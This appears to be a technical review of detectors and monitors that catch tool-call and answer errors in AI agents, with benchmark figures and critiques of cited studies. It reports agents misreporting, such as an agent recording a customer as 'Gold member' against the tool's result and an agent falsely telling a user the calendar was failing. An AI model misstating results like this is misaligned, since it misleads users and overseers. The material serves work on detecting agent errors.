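Signals that fail in different cases can work well together. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) tests this on exam-style questions. For three reasoning models answering psychology questions, the average AUROC was 0.73 for agreement among eight samples and 0.74 for the models' stated confidence averaged over eight samples. A combination of the two scores reached 0.76 with two samples. Nobody seems to have shown a comparable gain for tool calls, so an operator who already has a working probe has little reason to add a spectral detector.

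### Sampling agreement, from excellent to useless

Researchers disagree even more about sampling agreement, which treats a call as suspicious if the model writes something different when asked again:

| Study | Samples | Temperature | Calls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healy and colleagues | 3 | Not stated | Glaive, mostly calculators | Precision 0.99 to 1.00, recall 0.44 to 0.79 |
| Ye and colleagues | 10 | 1.0 | Berkeley leaderboard | AUROC 0.66 to 0.76 |
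| Bhandari and Lingthep | 4 | 0 for one, 0.7 for three | AgentDojo | AUROC 0.65 to 0.75 |
| Noël and colleagues | 5 | Not stated | Glaive | AUROC 0.50 to 0.51 for four models, 0.18 for one |

The figures from Ye and colleagues are for semantic entropy, which is closely related to agreement. The best result from Healy and colleagues corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.90, so the results across the four studies range from excellent to worse than guessing, even though two of the studies used the same source of data.

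The number of samples explains little of this. In the tests on psychology questions, going from two samples to eight raised the AUROC of agreement from 0.63 to 0.73. The subject mattered about as much. With eight samples, agreement for GPT-OSS-20B had an AUROC of 0.76 in psychology and 0.67 in law.

A more important factor is whether a model makes the same mistake every time. When the user's request is ambiguous, the samples will probably differ, so agreement will be low. But a model that habitually writes numbers as text will repeat the error in every sample, and agreement will be perfect. Sampling would miss most type errors of this sort, which made up about two thirds of the Glaive errors that Yeats and colleagues found for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

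The mix of errors differed between studies. Llama 3.1 8B was wrong on 22% of calls from the Glaive data in Noël's general sample, 28% in the study by Yeats and colleagues, 43% in the probe results of Healy and colleagues, and 61% in Noël's finance sample. The studies used different prompts, tools and matching rules, so an error by the model meant something different in each.

*GraphACM* (2026) shows how much the task alone can change the result. It reports how well several consistency measures predict whether an agent completes a whole task. One of them, UAS, had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.87 for three models on household tasks in a text-based simulator, but only 0.48 to 0.53 for the same models on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday app tasks. Some agents behaved very consistently but failed a task every time.

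The way a study labels hallucinations can push the score for agreement below chance. Noël and colleagues count any output that software cannot parse as a hallucination, including plain-text answers given in place of a tool call. If a model answers in plain text in all five samples, the samples agree perfectly but the output is still labeled wrong. This may be why agreement scored 0.18 for Gemma 4 2B, whose wrong calls were more consistent than its correct ones. Ye and colleagues excluded unparseable outputs, and Bhandari and Lingthep excluded steps with a missing call, so neither test had this problem.

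For the other four models that Noël and colleagues list, agreement had an AUROC between 0.500 and 0.512. These values are suspiciously close to 0.5. Even with 1,000 calls, 20% of them wrong, a useless detector's AUROC would typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.02 through chance alone. Most likely, the five samples were nearly always identical, so almost every call got the same score.

A temperature at or near 0 would have this effect, and the researchers used 0 when they collected the hidden states. If they also sampled at or near 0, their result shows only that sampling is useless when the samples don't vary. Noël and colleagues report in their conference abstract that token probabilities and agreement score 0.51 to 0.62 across all seven models, but the paper's table has results for only five, and several of those results fall outside this range.

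The precision of 1.0 reported by Healy and colleagues is too good in a different way. It means that the three samples practically never differed when the call was correct. This could happen with a calculator whose inputs the model only has to copy, or if the detector had access to the answer. The paper describes one of its two sampling scores as the likelihood that an output does not conflict with verified facts. If those facts included the reference call, which also determined the label, false alarms would be almost impossible. The paper does not describe the calculation in enough detail to tell whether they did.

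An AUROC of about 0.65 to 0.75, the middle of the range, is therefore the most believable estimate for a deployed agent. Both studies that found it report their sampling temperatures and compare the samples only with each other.

### Other reasons why rankings change

Token probabilities have also had mixed results. Yeats and colleagues found that perplexity had a mean AUROC of 0.62 in the smaller models, with a standard deviation of 0.22 between models. Perplexity was probably as good as a probe for some of these models and worse than guessing for others, so a study with two or three models could easily reach either conclusion.

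Noël reports that perplexity and mean log-probability both fail as detectors, but the reported AUROCs are inconsistent. The two scores rank calls in opposite order, so their AUROCs must be equal or sum to 1, depending on which direction counts as suspicious. Noël lists 0.79 and 0.61 for Mistral, and 0.27 and 0.53 for Qwen on finance calls. At least one AUROC in each pair must be wrong, unless the two scores cover different tokens. A score with an AUROC of 0.27 can still be informative, since reversing it would give 0.73, but the operator would need labelled calls to know to reverse it.

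How well a probe works depends heavily on where it reads the hidden states. Roy and colleagues found that the best layer for their trivia questions was 9% of the way through GPT-2 Small, 25% through Pythia-6.9B and 85% through Qwen2.5-7B. A study that uses the same relative depth for every model will therefore favour some of them. Bhandari and Lingthep found probes no better than token entropy, but they read only the final layer and stopped before the model had written the tool call. Noël and colleagues combined eight layers, read the call itself, and found probes far better than token probabilities.

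The choice of metric can reverse a ranking within one study. For example, weighted recall put Healy and colleagues' GPT-OSS-20B probe ahead of sampling. Accuracy can also mislead when errors are rare. In the same study, only about 11% of Qwen-7B's calls were wrong, so sampling was 94% accurate even though it missed more than half of the errors.

The token probabilities of a single output fairly consistently detect errors at least as well as agreement among several samples. This held in the main tests by Ye and colleagues, in the ordinary runs of Bhandari and Lingthep, and for four of the five models that Noël and colleagues list. The exception was Phi-4, which gave its wrong calls higher probabilities than its correct ones. An operator who can see token probabilities therefore has little reason to sample repeatedly, but should first check on labelled calls that low probabilities go with errors.

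## Checking the answer against what the tool returned

A model can misreport a tool's result even when its call was correct. Software can check the answer against the result in three main ways. Exact comparison uses ordinary code to match each value in the answer with a field in the result. A classifier is a small trained model that marks the words or sentences in the answer that the result does not support. A judge is a language model prompted to read both the result and the answer and give a verdict. Exact comparison makes the fewest mistakes but needs structured data. Classifiers can do well on answers like those in their training data, but judges and detectors trained on documents raise many more false alarms on tool results.

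### Comparing fields exactly

Suppose that the airline's system returns three flights, each with a departure time, a fare and a baggage rule, and the model lists them for the user. Code can then check the list as follows:

1. Read the model's list as structured records.
2. Convert the values to a standard form, so that "7:15 am" and "07:15" count as equal.
3. Pair each record with the one in the tool result that has the same flight number and date.
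4. Compare the fields in each pair, and look for missing or extra flights.

If the model writes a fare of 198 dollars instead of 189, one of the nine fields differs and the check raises an alarm. If the model leaves out the third flight, the other six fields all match, so only the search for missing flights finds the error. *Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (Hoang, 2026) scores a list zero if it has the wrong number of records, and otherwise by the share of fields that match. A later audit found that a list with the right number of flights could get a perfect score even if one of them was the wrong flight, because the score covered only flights with a counterpart in the tool's output.

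Prose is harder to check because the code first has to find the claims. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes a customer-service run in which GPT-5 looked up a customer's membership and the tool returned "regular". The customer insisted on being a Gold member, and the model wrote "Gold member" as a fact in its handover note to a human colleague. The benchmark counted the run as a success because the agent had looked up the customer and made no unauthorised changes. If the note had a separate membership field, a one-line comparison with the tool's output would catch this error.

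Numbers are easier to find than other claims. *LettucePrevent* checks numbers against the source while the model is still writing. On 942 summarisation prompts from RAGTruth, a standard set of document-based answers with labelled hallucinations, this cut unsupported numbers from 68 to 23 for Qwen2.5 14B and from 157 to 22 for Mistral 7B. It slowed generation by 5% to 9%. But this kind of check can't detect a fare given for the wrong flight, and it would reject the correct total of two fares. The monitor in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) checks totals by recalculating them from the rows that the tool returned.

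An answer can also match an incomplete result. When a tool silently returned only part of the data, that monitor did not act in 224 of 324 runs, because it starts only after an error message. Even if it had run, an answer calculated from the returned rows would have looked grounded.

### How often models alter records

Hoang works for AwardWise, a company with a flight-search agent, and has measured how faithfully models copy its search results. *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents*, the first study, was a paper at an ICML 2026 workshop and used real flight data saved from two search services. The agent presented the results of 50 queries in four formats, for a total of 200 trials. In three of the formats, the model rewrote the data as a Markdown table, a JSON block or output restricted to a schema. Average field fidelity in these formats was 0.87 to 0.89, which Hoang also describes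 as corruption of 11% to 13% of the cells. The errors included wrong times, shortened names and missing rows, and none triggered an error message.

The share of cells that the model changed was probably lower. According to Hoang's later study, the first study already gave a score of zero to any table with the wrong number of rows, so a table missing one flight counts as entirely corrupted.

In the fourth format, the software sent the records straight to the user's screen, next to the model's text. This guaranteed 100% fidelity and was 3.8 times faster than the Markdown table.

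The second study covered whole conversations, with follow-up requests such as "only afternoon departures". In one version of the agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash received all the records and rewrote the list at every turn. In the version that AwardWise uses, the model only translated each request into filter settings, and code then filtered and displayed the records. Each version gave 339 answers, of which 45.7% were entirely correct when the model rewrote the list and 92.3% when code displayed it.

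Accuracy depended mostly on the length of the list. Hoang gave the model the first 5 to 100 rows of the same search results and asked the same question each time. The share of correct answers fell from 83% with 5 rows to 6% with 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, with no errors up to 25 rows and half of its answers correct at 198. All the tested models are well behind the current frontier, so newer ones can probably copy longer lists. Still, the base rate of answer errors depends on how much data the tool returns, so an operator who tests an agent on short results may badly underestimate it.

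Hoang also examined 99 failed answers from the tests of list length. In 96 of them, nearly every value was correct but the list contained the wrong set of flights. In one conversation, the model showed 55 of 74 flights. When the user asked for the afternoon departures, it listed 45 instead of 11. A detector that only looks for unsupported statements would pass the list of 55, because every flight on it is real.

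### When a learned detector is unnecessary

An exact check of a whole list needs the correct list in structured form. If the software has that list, it can usually show it to the user directly, so there is nothing to check. This works for flight lists, account balances and order histories, as long as the user wants the records themselves and the operator controls the display. Showing the list directly can also be much cheaper. In Hoang's tests, a correct answer cost about 1.2 cents at any list length when code displayed the rows. When the model rewrote lists of more than 100 rows, a correct answer cost $2.53, although that figure rests on a single correct answer.

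Displaying the records directly does not prevent call errors. The AwardWise version failed 26 times, and in 22 of them the model had chosen the wrong filter settings. An operator might therefore drop the answer detector and keep a call detector.

Exact comparison is still useful when the model has to write the values itself, as in an email that confirms a fare. A learned detector is mainly needed for claims that don't correspond to a single field in the tool's output. If the tool result lists a ticket as non-refundable and the model recommends it "in case your plans change", the advice can be wrong even if every number is right.

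The reference data can be wrong too. For one group of follow-up requests, the version with direct display at first seemed to do slightly worse, with 14 of 27 answers correct compared with 16 of 27 for the other version. Hoang traced this to three defects in the test. After Hoang fixed them, the version with direct display got 25 of 25 correct and the other got 12 of 25.

### HaluGate, a classifier in production software

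HaluGate is the hallucination detector in vLLM Semantic Router, which vLLM (2026) describes as a system between users and models that chooses a model for each request and filters unsafe content. vLLM illustrates HaluGate with a question about when the Eiffel Tower was built. The tool returns 1887–1889 and a height of 330 metres, and the model answers with 1950 and 500 metres. The check has five steps:

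1. A small classifier called Sentinel reads the user's prompt and decides whether the answer will need fact-checking. Creative, coding and opinion requests skip the remaining steps.
2. The router collects the tool result, the user's question and the model's answer.
3. A second classifier reads all three and gives each token of the answer a score for being unsupported. It marks tokens that score above 0.8 and joins neighbouring ones, which here gives "1950" and "500 meters".
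4. A third model compares each marked passage with the tool result. It can find that the result contradicts the passage, supports it or does neither. The router drops supported passages as false alarms.
5. Depending on the settings, the router adds a warning to the response's technical headers or to its text, blocks the answer, or only logs the problem.

If a factual question arrives and there is no tool result to compare the answer with, the router labels the answer as unverified.

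The whole check takes a median of 76 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Long tool results take longer to check. According to vLLM, the token classifier alone takes about 125 milliseconds with 4,000 tokens of context and 365 milliseconds with 16,000.

The published accuracy figures cover only parts of the pipeline, and vLLM does not report precision or recall for the whole. Sentinel correctly classified 96.4% of the prompts in its validation data. The token classifier has an F1 of 59% on hallucinated tokens. According to vLLM, it misses nearly half of the hallucinations and a third of its flags are false, which means a precision of about 67% and a recall of about 53%. The comparison in step 4 should raise precision, but it can only remove flags, so it cannot find errors that the token classifier missed.

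Scores for tokens also differ from scores for answers. A detector can catch a bad answer by flagging one wrong token, so recall per answer may be higher than 53%. But false alarms add up over the tokens of an answer, as they do over the calls of a task. If each supported token had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 26% of correct 300-token answers would contain at least one. The two kinds of score are easy to confuse. vLLM Semantic Router's *TruthLens* (2025), a design proposal for the same software, lists 79.22% as the token F1 of LettuceDetect-large, an earlier detector of the same type. Kovács, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Document Grounding*, give 79.2% as that detector's F1 for whole answers.

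HaluGate's design suits question answering better than agents. The llm-semantic-router model card for *HaluGate Sentinel* lists "Implement quicksort in Python" as a prompt that needs no check, so a coding agent's false report of a test result might never reach the token classifier. A request to book a flight isn't a factual question either, so the answer to it might also go unchecked. An agent's operator would probably do better to skip Sentinel and check every answer that follows a tool result. HaluGate would still miss omissions, such as a fare left out of the answer, because it can only mark tokens that are in the answer.

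*TruthLens* also recommends alarm thresholds by field, from 0.3–0.5 for medicine to 0.8–0.9 for creative writing. These are not measured values, and they do not follow from the formula in the proposal:

τ = 1 / (1 + λ(1 − π)/π)

Here λ is the harm from a missed error divided by the harm from a false alarm, and π is the base rate. With λ = 10 and a base rate of 5%, the formula gives a threshold of 0.005, which would flag almost everything. It also raises the threshold as hallucinations become more common, which makes no sense. If the scores are accurate probabilities, the break-even rule gives 1 / (1 + λ), or about 0.09, at any base rate.

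The vLLM Semantic Router's current documentation, *hallucination detection*, lists thresholds of 0.6 for Sentinel and 0.8 for the token classifier, and detection is off by default. KR Labs, the developer of LettuceDetect, says the router now also supports the second version of its detectors, so vLLM's accuracy figures may no longer apply to the detector a new user would run.

### ToolHACE: building a test for answer errors

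The largest test of answer checking on tool results is ToolHACE, which Ivanov and colleagues published in October 2026. It has 48,741 examples, 11,606 of them for testing. Ivanov and colleagues started from ToolACE, a collection of 11,300 conversations with tool calls, and inserted most of the errors by editing either the answer or the tool result:

| Class | Test cases | Typical edit | Confirmed by people |
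|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5,252 | None | 97% |
| Contradiction | 1,196 | Change values in the tool result | 96% |
| Unsupported addition | 2,316 | Delete fields from the tool result, or add details to the answer | 93% |
| Impossible action | 1,521 | Add an offer or claim that no available tool supports | 90% |
| Omission | 1,321 | Leave relevant information out of the answer | 97% |

The last column comes from ten annotators who each reviewed 50 examples. Most of their disagreements with the labels were about borderline cases, such as whether an offer of further help counts as an addition.

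Inserted errors can contain giveaways. In the first version of ToolHACE, 99% of the impossible actions ended with a sentence beginning "Would you like", so a detector could recognise them without reading the tool result. Answers with additions were also longer than correct ones, and answers with omissions were shorter. Ivanov and colleagues reworded the endings and added correct answers with the same patterns, but subtler giveaways may remain.

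They also had four small open models write 9,163 answers without any editing. Two language models judged these answers, and GPT-4o reviewed every case that both had flagged. They found errors in 2,155 answers (about 24%). In the test set, 6,354 of the 11,606 cases (55%) are errors.

### Results on ToolHACE

Detectors trained on ToolHACE's own training data did far better than the others. The table gives average F1 scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for detecting that an answer contains an error and for locating the wrong words:

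| Detector | Whole answer | Wrong words |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ToolHACE | 93–95 | 65–79 |
| Prompted GPT-4o, GPT-5.4-mini and Kimi 2.6 | 65–66 | 66–68 |
| Trained on RAGTruth documents | 58–72 | 32–44 |
| Trained on PsiloQA, questions about Wikipedia | 29–56 | 5–44 |
| Trained on edited tool conversations from Glaive | 51–57 | 24–47 |

The first row covers the four main models: two small text encoders and two Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters. The scores for wrong words are inflated because they include only errors whose type the detector identified correctly, leaving out missed errors and false alarms on correct answers.

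Ivanov and colleagues conclude that a detector needs training data from the target setting. The Glaive results show that tool data alone is not enough. Detectors trained on Glaive learned from 45,584 tool conversations with similar inserted errors, yet they did no better on whole answers than most detectors trained on RAGTruth. One reason may be that only 14% of the Glaive examples were correct. Detectors trained on ToolHACE probably get part of their advantage from learning what its particular errors look like, and they would lose that part on a company's own tools.

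The best detector lost most of its advantage when tested in Russian. Its average F1 fell from 95.4 to 46.6, and its F1 for omissions fell from 93.3 to 0.8. Its score for wrong words fell only from 79.0 to 73.8, presumably because that score ignores errors the detector missed.

The results table contradicts the surrounding text on both omissions and wrong words. According to the text, even the best Qwen models trained on ToolHACE were weak at detecting omissions, but their F1 scores in the table are 90.1 and 93.3. The prompted models did score low, at 38 to 58, as did the Qwen models trained on RAGTruth, at 7 to 13. Also according to the text, adding examples to the prompt sharply reduced the scores for wrong words. In the table, those scores changed by at most two points, and GPT-4o's rose slightly. The table is the better guide because the text may describe an earlier set of results.

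### From F1 to false alarms

ToolHACE's F1 scores do not give the precision that a deployed detector will have, but they are detailed enough to estimate it. The F1 for each error type seems to come from comparing that type with the 5,252 correct answers and ignoring the other errors. If n is the number of errors of one type, R the recall for that type and F the false-positive rate, then

F1 = 2Rn / (n(1 + R) + 5,252F)

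A detector that flags everything has R = F = 1, which gives 31.3 for contradictions, 46.9 for additions and 36.7 for impossible actions. One of the detectors trained on PsiloQA flagged almost everything, and its scores match these values to within 0.1. The formulas for the three error types, together with the F1 for correct answers, make four equations with four unknowns: the three recalls and the false-positive rate. Solving them gives approximately:

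| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at a 5% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B trained on ToolHACE | 98% | 2.6% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-2B trained on RAGTruth | 74% | 12% | 25% |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 94% | 35% | 13% |
| Kimi 2.6, prompted | 96% | 34% | 13% |

Recall covers the three error types together and leaves out omissions. The prompted models catch nearly all of these errors, but they also flag about a third of the correct answers. Their F1 scores are close to those of the better document-trained detectors, even though those detectors make the opposite mistake of missing errors. The detector trained on RAGTruth would do less harm than a prompted model on a booking site that blocks flagged answers. An operator able to review many answers would find more errors with a prompted model.

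The false-positive rates may be lower in ordinary use, because Ivanov and colleagues deliberately added correct answers that resemble errors to the test set. The instructions for the prompted models may also have raised the rates. They describe an unsolicited offer at the end of an answer as a typical hallucination, but the test set contains correct answers with offers that an available tool supports. A prompted model with clearer instructions might produce far fewer false positives.

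### General detectors on code and tool output

Kovács and colleagues report precision separately for different kinds of evidence. They inserted small errors into correct answers about research papers, software documentation (README files), Wikipedia pages, code and the output of developer tools, such as test failures and search results. They then trained a detector with 2 billion parameters on all of these sources, along with RAGTruth and PsiloQA, and compared it with the prompted model gpt-oss-120b:

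| Evidence | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 of gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| README files | 89% | 84% | 87% | 67% |
| Wikipedia | 84% | 80% | 82% | 66% |
| Research papers | 75% | 75% | 75% | 60% |
| Tool output | 74% | 70% | 72% | 33% |
| Code | 60% | 61% | 60% | 18% |

These figures count characters, so a precision of 74% means that 74% of the characters the detector marked were unsupported. For whole answers about tool output, its F1 was 91%, in data where half of the answers had errors. If precision and recall were about equal, the false-positive rate would be around 9%, and precision would fall to about 34% if only 5% of answers had errors.

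The trained detector lost some accuracy between documents and tool output, while the score of the prompted model halved. Off-the-shelf detectors did even worse on the code answers, about half of which contained errors. Kovács and colleagues tested four that are meant to check whether any text is grounded. Their model card, *lettucedect-v2-qwen-2b*, adds the balanced accuracy of each, which is the average of recall and the share of correct answers left unflagged. The false-positive rate in the last column follows from these figures:

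| Detector | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 50% | 86% | 87% |
| Lynx-8B | 52% | 73% | 68% |
| Granite Guardian 4.1 8B | 53% | 90% | 82% |
| MiniCheck-7B | 50% | 100% | 100% |

MiniCheck flagged every answer, and the other three were barely better than random flagging. Their F1 scores were between 61% and 67%, while flagging every answer gives 67% on this test. According to the model card, the detectors flag so many answers because a newly written patch does not appear word for word in the evidence. An answer that only repeats a departure time should cause less trouble, but a similar problem could arise whenever an agent has to combine or convert values from a tool.

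Stronger models don't reliably solve this. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* tested 14 models as judges of agent runs, half of which contained an inserted error in the plan, a tool call or the reading of a result. GPT-5.4 was the most accurate in English, at 72.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate in Chinese, at 64.6%. No other model exceeded 55% in Chinese, where guessing gives 50%. Fine-tuning two small Qwen3 models on 5,000 pairs of correct and altered examples raised their scores on the benchmark's own test but lowered them on agent runs from AgentHallu, whose errors people had labelled.

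## What the system does after an alarm

A detector only produces a score. When that score triggers an alarm, the surrounding software can log it, ask the user, make the agent try again, send the case to a reviewer or block the call. The choice of response largely determines how many false alarms an operator can tolerate. It also determines how many errors the alarms prevent, because agents often fail to recover from a block, and people who have to approve an agent's actions miss most of the dangerous ones.

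### The precision each response needs

Take the payment agent again, where a wrong payment costs $40 to put right. With some made-up but plausible costs, acting on an alarm would pay above these break-even precisions:

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Share of wrong payments prevented | Break-even precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log entry | Almost nothing | None until someone reads it | Close to 0 |
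| Retry | $0.02 | 40% | 0.1% |
| Confirmation by the user | $0.40 | 100% | 1% |
| Outside reviewer | $3 | 90% | 8% |
| Cancelled payment | $20 | 100% | 33% |

A retry looks like the best value if we assume that retrying a correct payment never makes it wrong. If 5% of retried correct payments came out wrong, a false alarm would cost $2.02 on average, and the break-even precision would rise to 11%. The figure for the user depends on the assumption that users notice every wrong payment. Published tests offer little support for either assumption.

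### Naming the unsupported argument

The detector of Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, which they call the Latent Critic, names the argument that has no basis in the conversation, so the software can respond more precisely. It is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes a model's hidden states while the model's own weights stay fixed. It works in three steps:

1. The model writes its tool call as usual. The adapter processes the same tokens in parallel, and the software ignores its output.
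2. When the call is complete, the software adds a special trigger token.
3. The adapter writes a short label: `ok`, `wrong_tool`, or `ungrounded` followed by the argument's name, such as `date`.

The researchers trained the adapter on 16,000 labelled calls to produce the label but not the call. On Qwen3-4B, it named exactly the right arguments 84% of the time. It added 58 milliseconds per call in a standalone test, while a separate judge with 4 billion parameters took 884 milliseconds.

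They tested it on tasks similar to the training data and on unfamiliar ones from ToolAlpaca, a collection of scenarios built on real software interfaces. Even the similar tasks used tools that were not in the training data. The AUROCs for detecting ungrounded arguments were:

| Detector | Qwen3-4B, similar tasks | Qwen3-4B, unfamiliar tasks | Llama-xLAM-2-8B, similar tasks | Llama-xLAM-2-8B, unfamiliar tasks |
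|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Critic | 0.966 | 0.925 | 0.926 | 0.649 |
| Fine-tuned judge | 0.915 | 0.884 | 0.903 | 0.630 |
| Linear probe | 0.782 | 0.616 | 0.833 | 0.514 |

The Critic's lead over the judge is modest, and neither worked well on unfamiliar tasks with the Llama model. The judge was a small model trained on the same data as the Critic, so the results don't show how a frontier model would compare. The comparison with the probe is slightly uneven because the probe's test left out calls to the wrong tool.

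Simpler methods did poorly. With Qwen3-4B, token entropy had an AUROC of 0.67 on the similar tasks and 0.49 on the unfamiliar ones, which fits the idea that models often invent arguments confidently. A literal search for the argument's value in the conversation scored 0.67 and 0.73. About half of the invented values appeared somewhere in the conversation, so a provenance check would miss many of them unless it also considered what each value referred to.

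At fixed false-positive rates, the detectors caught these shares of the errors on the similar tasks with Qwen3-4B:

| False-positive rate | Latent Critic | Judge | Probe | Critic's precision at a 5% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 38.7% | 28.3% | 3.8% | 67% |
| 5% | 75.5% | 63.2% | 20.8% | 44% |
| 10% | 97.2% | 70.8% | 41.5% | 34% |
| 20% | 98.1% | 83.0% | 66.0% | 21% |

The first row is the least certain. Only about 197 of the 303 test calls had no ungrounded argument, so a false-positive rate of 1% means two false alarms. If the true rate at that threshold were 3%, precision would be 40%, not 67%. On the unfamiliar tasks, the Critic caught 38.9% at the same false-positive rate, but with a threshold fitted to those tasks. A threshold carried over from the first test might produce more or fewer false alarms.

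### What the agent does after a block

Vijayvargiya and Lokesh then let the Critic block calls while an agent worked on 500 of the similar tasks. In one version, the agent received only a generic error saying that the software had blocked the call because of a hallucination. In the other, the error named the argument. The study measures precision and recall for the arguments in executed calls, not for alarms:

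| | No detector | Generic block | Block naming the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executed arguments that were correct (precision) | 49.7% | 66.1% | 69.8% |
| Required arguments that the agent executed (recall) | 54.8% | 41.9% | 54.4% |
| Correct calls blocked | None | 9.4% | 2.9% |
| Recovery after a block | Not applicable | 23.9% | 37.0% |
| Tasks completed | 16.4% | 20.3% | 22.1% |

The generic block prevented wrong arguments but left more of the user's request undone. Naming the argument kept the gain in precision and lost almost no recall.

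Both versions used the same detector, so the drop in the share of correct calls blocked, from 9.4% to 2.9%, must come from what the agent did after an alarm. When it got a generic error, the agent often guessed new values for the same argument or changed arguments that had been right. The Critic may have judged calls less accurately in the confused conversations that followed.

Even with the better message, nearly four in five tasks failed. On 200 unfamiliar tasks, success stayed at about 2% with or without the Critic, and naming the argument reduced false blocks only from 15.9% to 13.2%. Only 27% of the failed runs on these tasks contained an ungrounded argument or a wrong tool. The others failed for reasons this detector does not address, such as malformed calls. A more capable agent would presumably complete more tasks and make better use of the error messages.

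One failed run began with the request "Schedule a project sync with Sarah." The agent guessed the date, time and duration, and the software blocked the call and named all three. The agent then asked the user only for the day and time, and guessed the duration again. After a second block, it told the user that it was having trouble accessing the calendar, although nothing was wrong with the calendar. The blocks had turned a call error into an answer error.

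The message in that run said only that the agent had hallucinated the arguments. An instruction to ask the user for each missing value might work better, but the study did not test one. The software could also bypass the agent and ask the user directly.

### When a retry or warning does harm

A retry can also spoil a task that was going well. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small model to predict at each step whether an agent's run would fail. When the predicted probability of failure exceeded 60%, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or let the action stand and added a warning. It could do this up to three times per task. On 100 questions that required combining several facts, the shares of correct answers were:

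| Agent's model | No intervention | Retry | Warning | Retry only in runs that would fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57% | 55% | 50% | 65% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70% | 69% | 67% | 75% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64% | 38% | 37% | 68% |

Write p for the share of runs that fail without intervention, r for the share of those that the intervention rescues, and d for the share of successful runs that it spoils. The change in the success rate is then

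pr − (1 − p)d

and intervening helps only if p > d / (r + d). For an agent that usually succeeds, even a small d can outweigh the rescued runs.

The detector's accuracy matters more than Vasudev and colleagues conclude. They call it secondary because their detector had an AUROC of 0.94 and still did harm. But that AUROC describes single steps from only 21 tasks, and false alarms accumulate over a run. A run without an alarm continues as it would have without the detector, so MiniMax's drop from 64% to 38% means that at least four in ten of the runs that would have succeeded had a false alarm. For Qwen, the detector at the same threshold gave 51% correct answers in a test where intervening equally often at random steps gave 49%, so its alarms were evidently not very accurate in use.

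The last column of the table suggests that a retry would rescue just 11% to 18% of failing runs, even if the software intervened only in those runs. Choosing the better of two complete runs would raise the success rate by 7 to 11 percentage points if the choice were always right. This would suit research questions, but an agent that buys tickets can't complete the purchase twice and keep the better one.

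More detailed feedback did not always help. When the agent's own model wrote an explanation for each warning, Qwen's success rate rose from 50% to 54%, but MiniMax's fell from 37% to 25%. The Latent Critic's messages may have worked better because they identified a specific argument, usually correctly, instead of predicting failure in general.

Intervening did help when most runs failed without it. Warnings raised Qwen's success rate in a simulated household from 5.8% to 8.6%. Results from a 50-task pilot had suggested a benefit, because 89% of runs failed without intervention, which was above the break-even rate of 82% calculated from estimates of 12% for r and 56% for d. Vasudev and colleagues recommend such a pilot before any deployment. It would need more tasks when one outcome is rare, because at a success rate of 11%, even three runs of each of the 50 tasks give only about 16 successes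 from which to estimate d.

### Whether people read the warnings

A confirmation prompt prevents an error only if the user notices the error. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the coding agent approve 97% of requests to run a command or change a file. They reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they don't approve everything automatically.

Anthropic also commissioned a study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected it 13.6% of the time overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for that check, and people might be more careful with their own projects than in a test. Still, the decline suggests that frequent prompts make people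 less attentive.

In the payment example, with a detector that had 12% precision at a 5% base rate, asking users for confirmation after an alarm gained $1,598 per 1,000 payments, provided that they caught every wrong payment they saw. If they caught 13.6% of them, the gain would be $112, and if they caught 5%, there would be a loss of $36. Users can probably spot a wrong amount more easily than a dangerous command, but the value of a prompt still depends heavily on their attention. Where the law requires human oversight, users who approve prompts by reflex would provide little of it.

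Asking the user an open question might help. They can approve "Book the flight for 26 March?" without reading it, but have to think of a date to answer "On which date do you want to fly?" This is another reason to prefer a detector that names the argument.

### Evidence from hospitals

When a doctor enters a prescription, hospital software may warn of an allergy, an excessive dose or a dangerous combination of drugs, and the doctor can usually override it. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, estimate that clinicians override 79.8% of warnings about drug combinations.

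Many of these overrides are correct. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) covered 23 studies of various kinds of warning. Across those studies, the share of overrides that reviewers of patient records judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) caution that a high override rate doesn't prove that clinicians have stopped paying attention. They recommend looking for a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline.

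Clinicians do override real warnings, though. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) studied 24,849 primary care warnings from a system that had already removed many unimportant ones. Doctors accepted 40% of them. Of 496 overrides by the doctors who overrode most often, 68% were appropriate. If this share held for all overrides and every accepted warning was real, doctors ignored about a third of the real warnings.

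In one intensive-care study that Poly and colleagues reviewed, there were 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. Part of this difference follows from the definition, because reviewers call an override inappropriate when the patient is at risk. Direct evidence of harm is limited, as only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues found measured clinical outcomes.

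A few rules can cause a large share of the alarms. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at one hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 warnings of the most severe kind. Half of the warnings were for one combination of two types of blood thinner. Agent operators should likewise count false alarms by tool and argument, since fixing one bad rule may prevent more of them than raising the threshold for everything.

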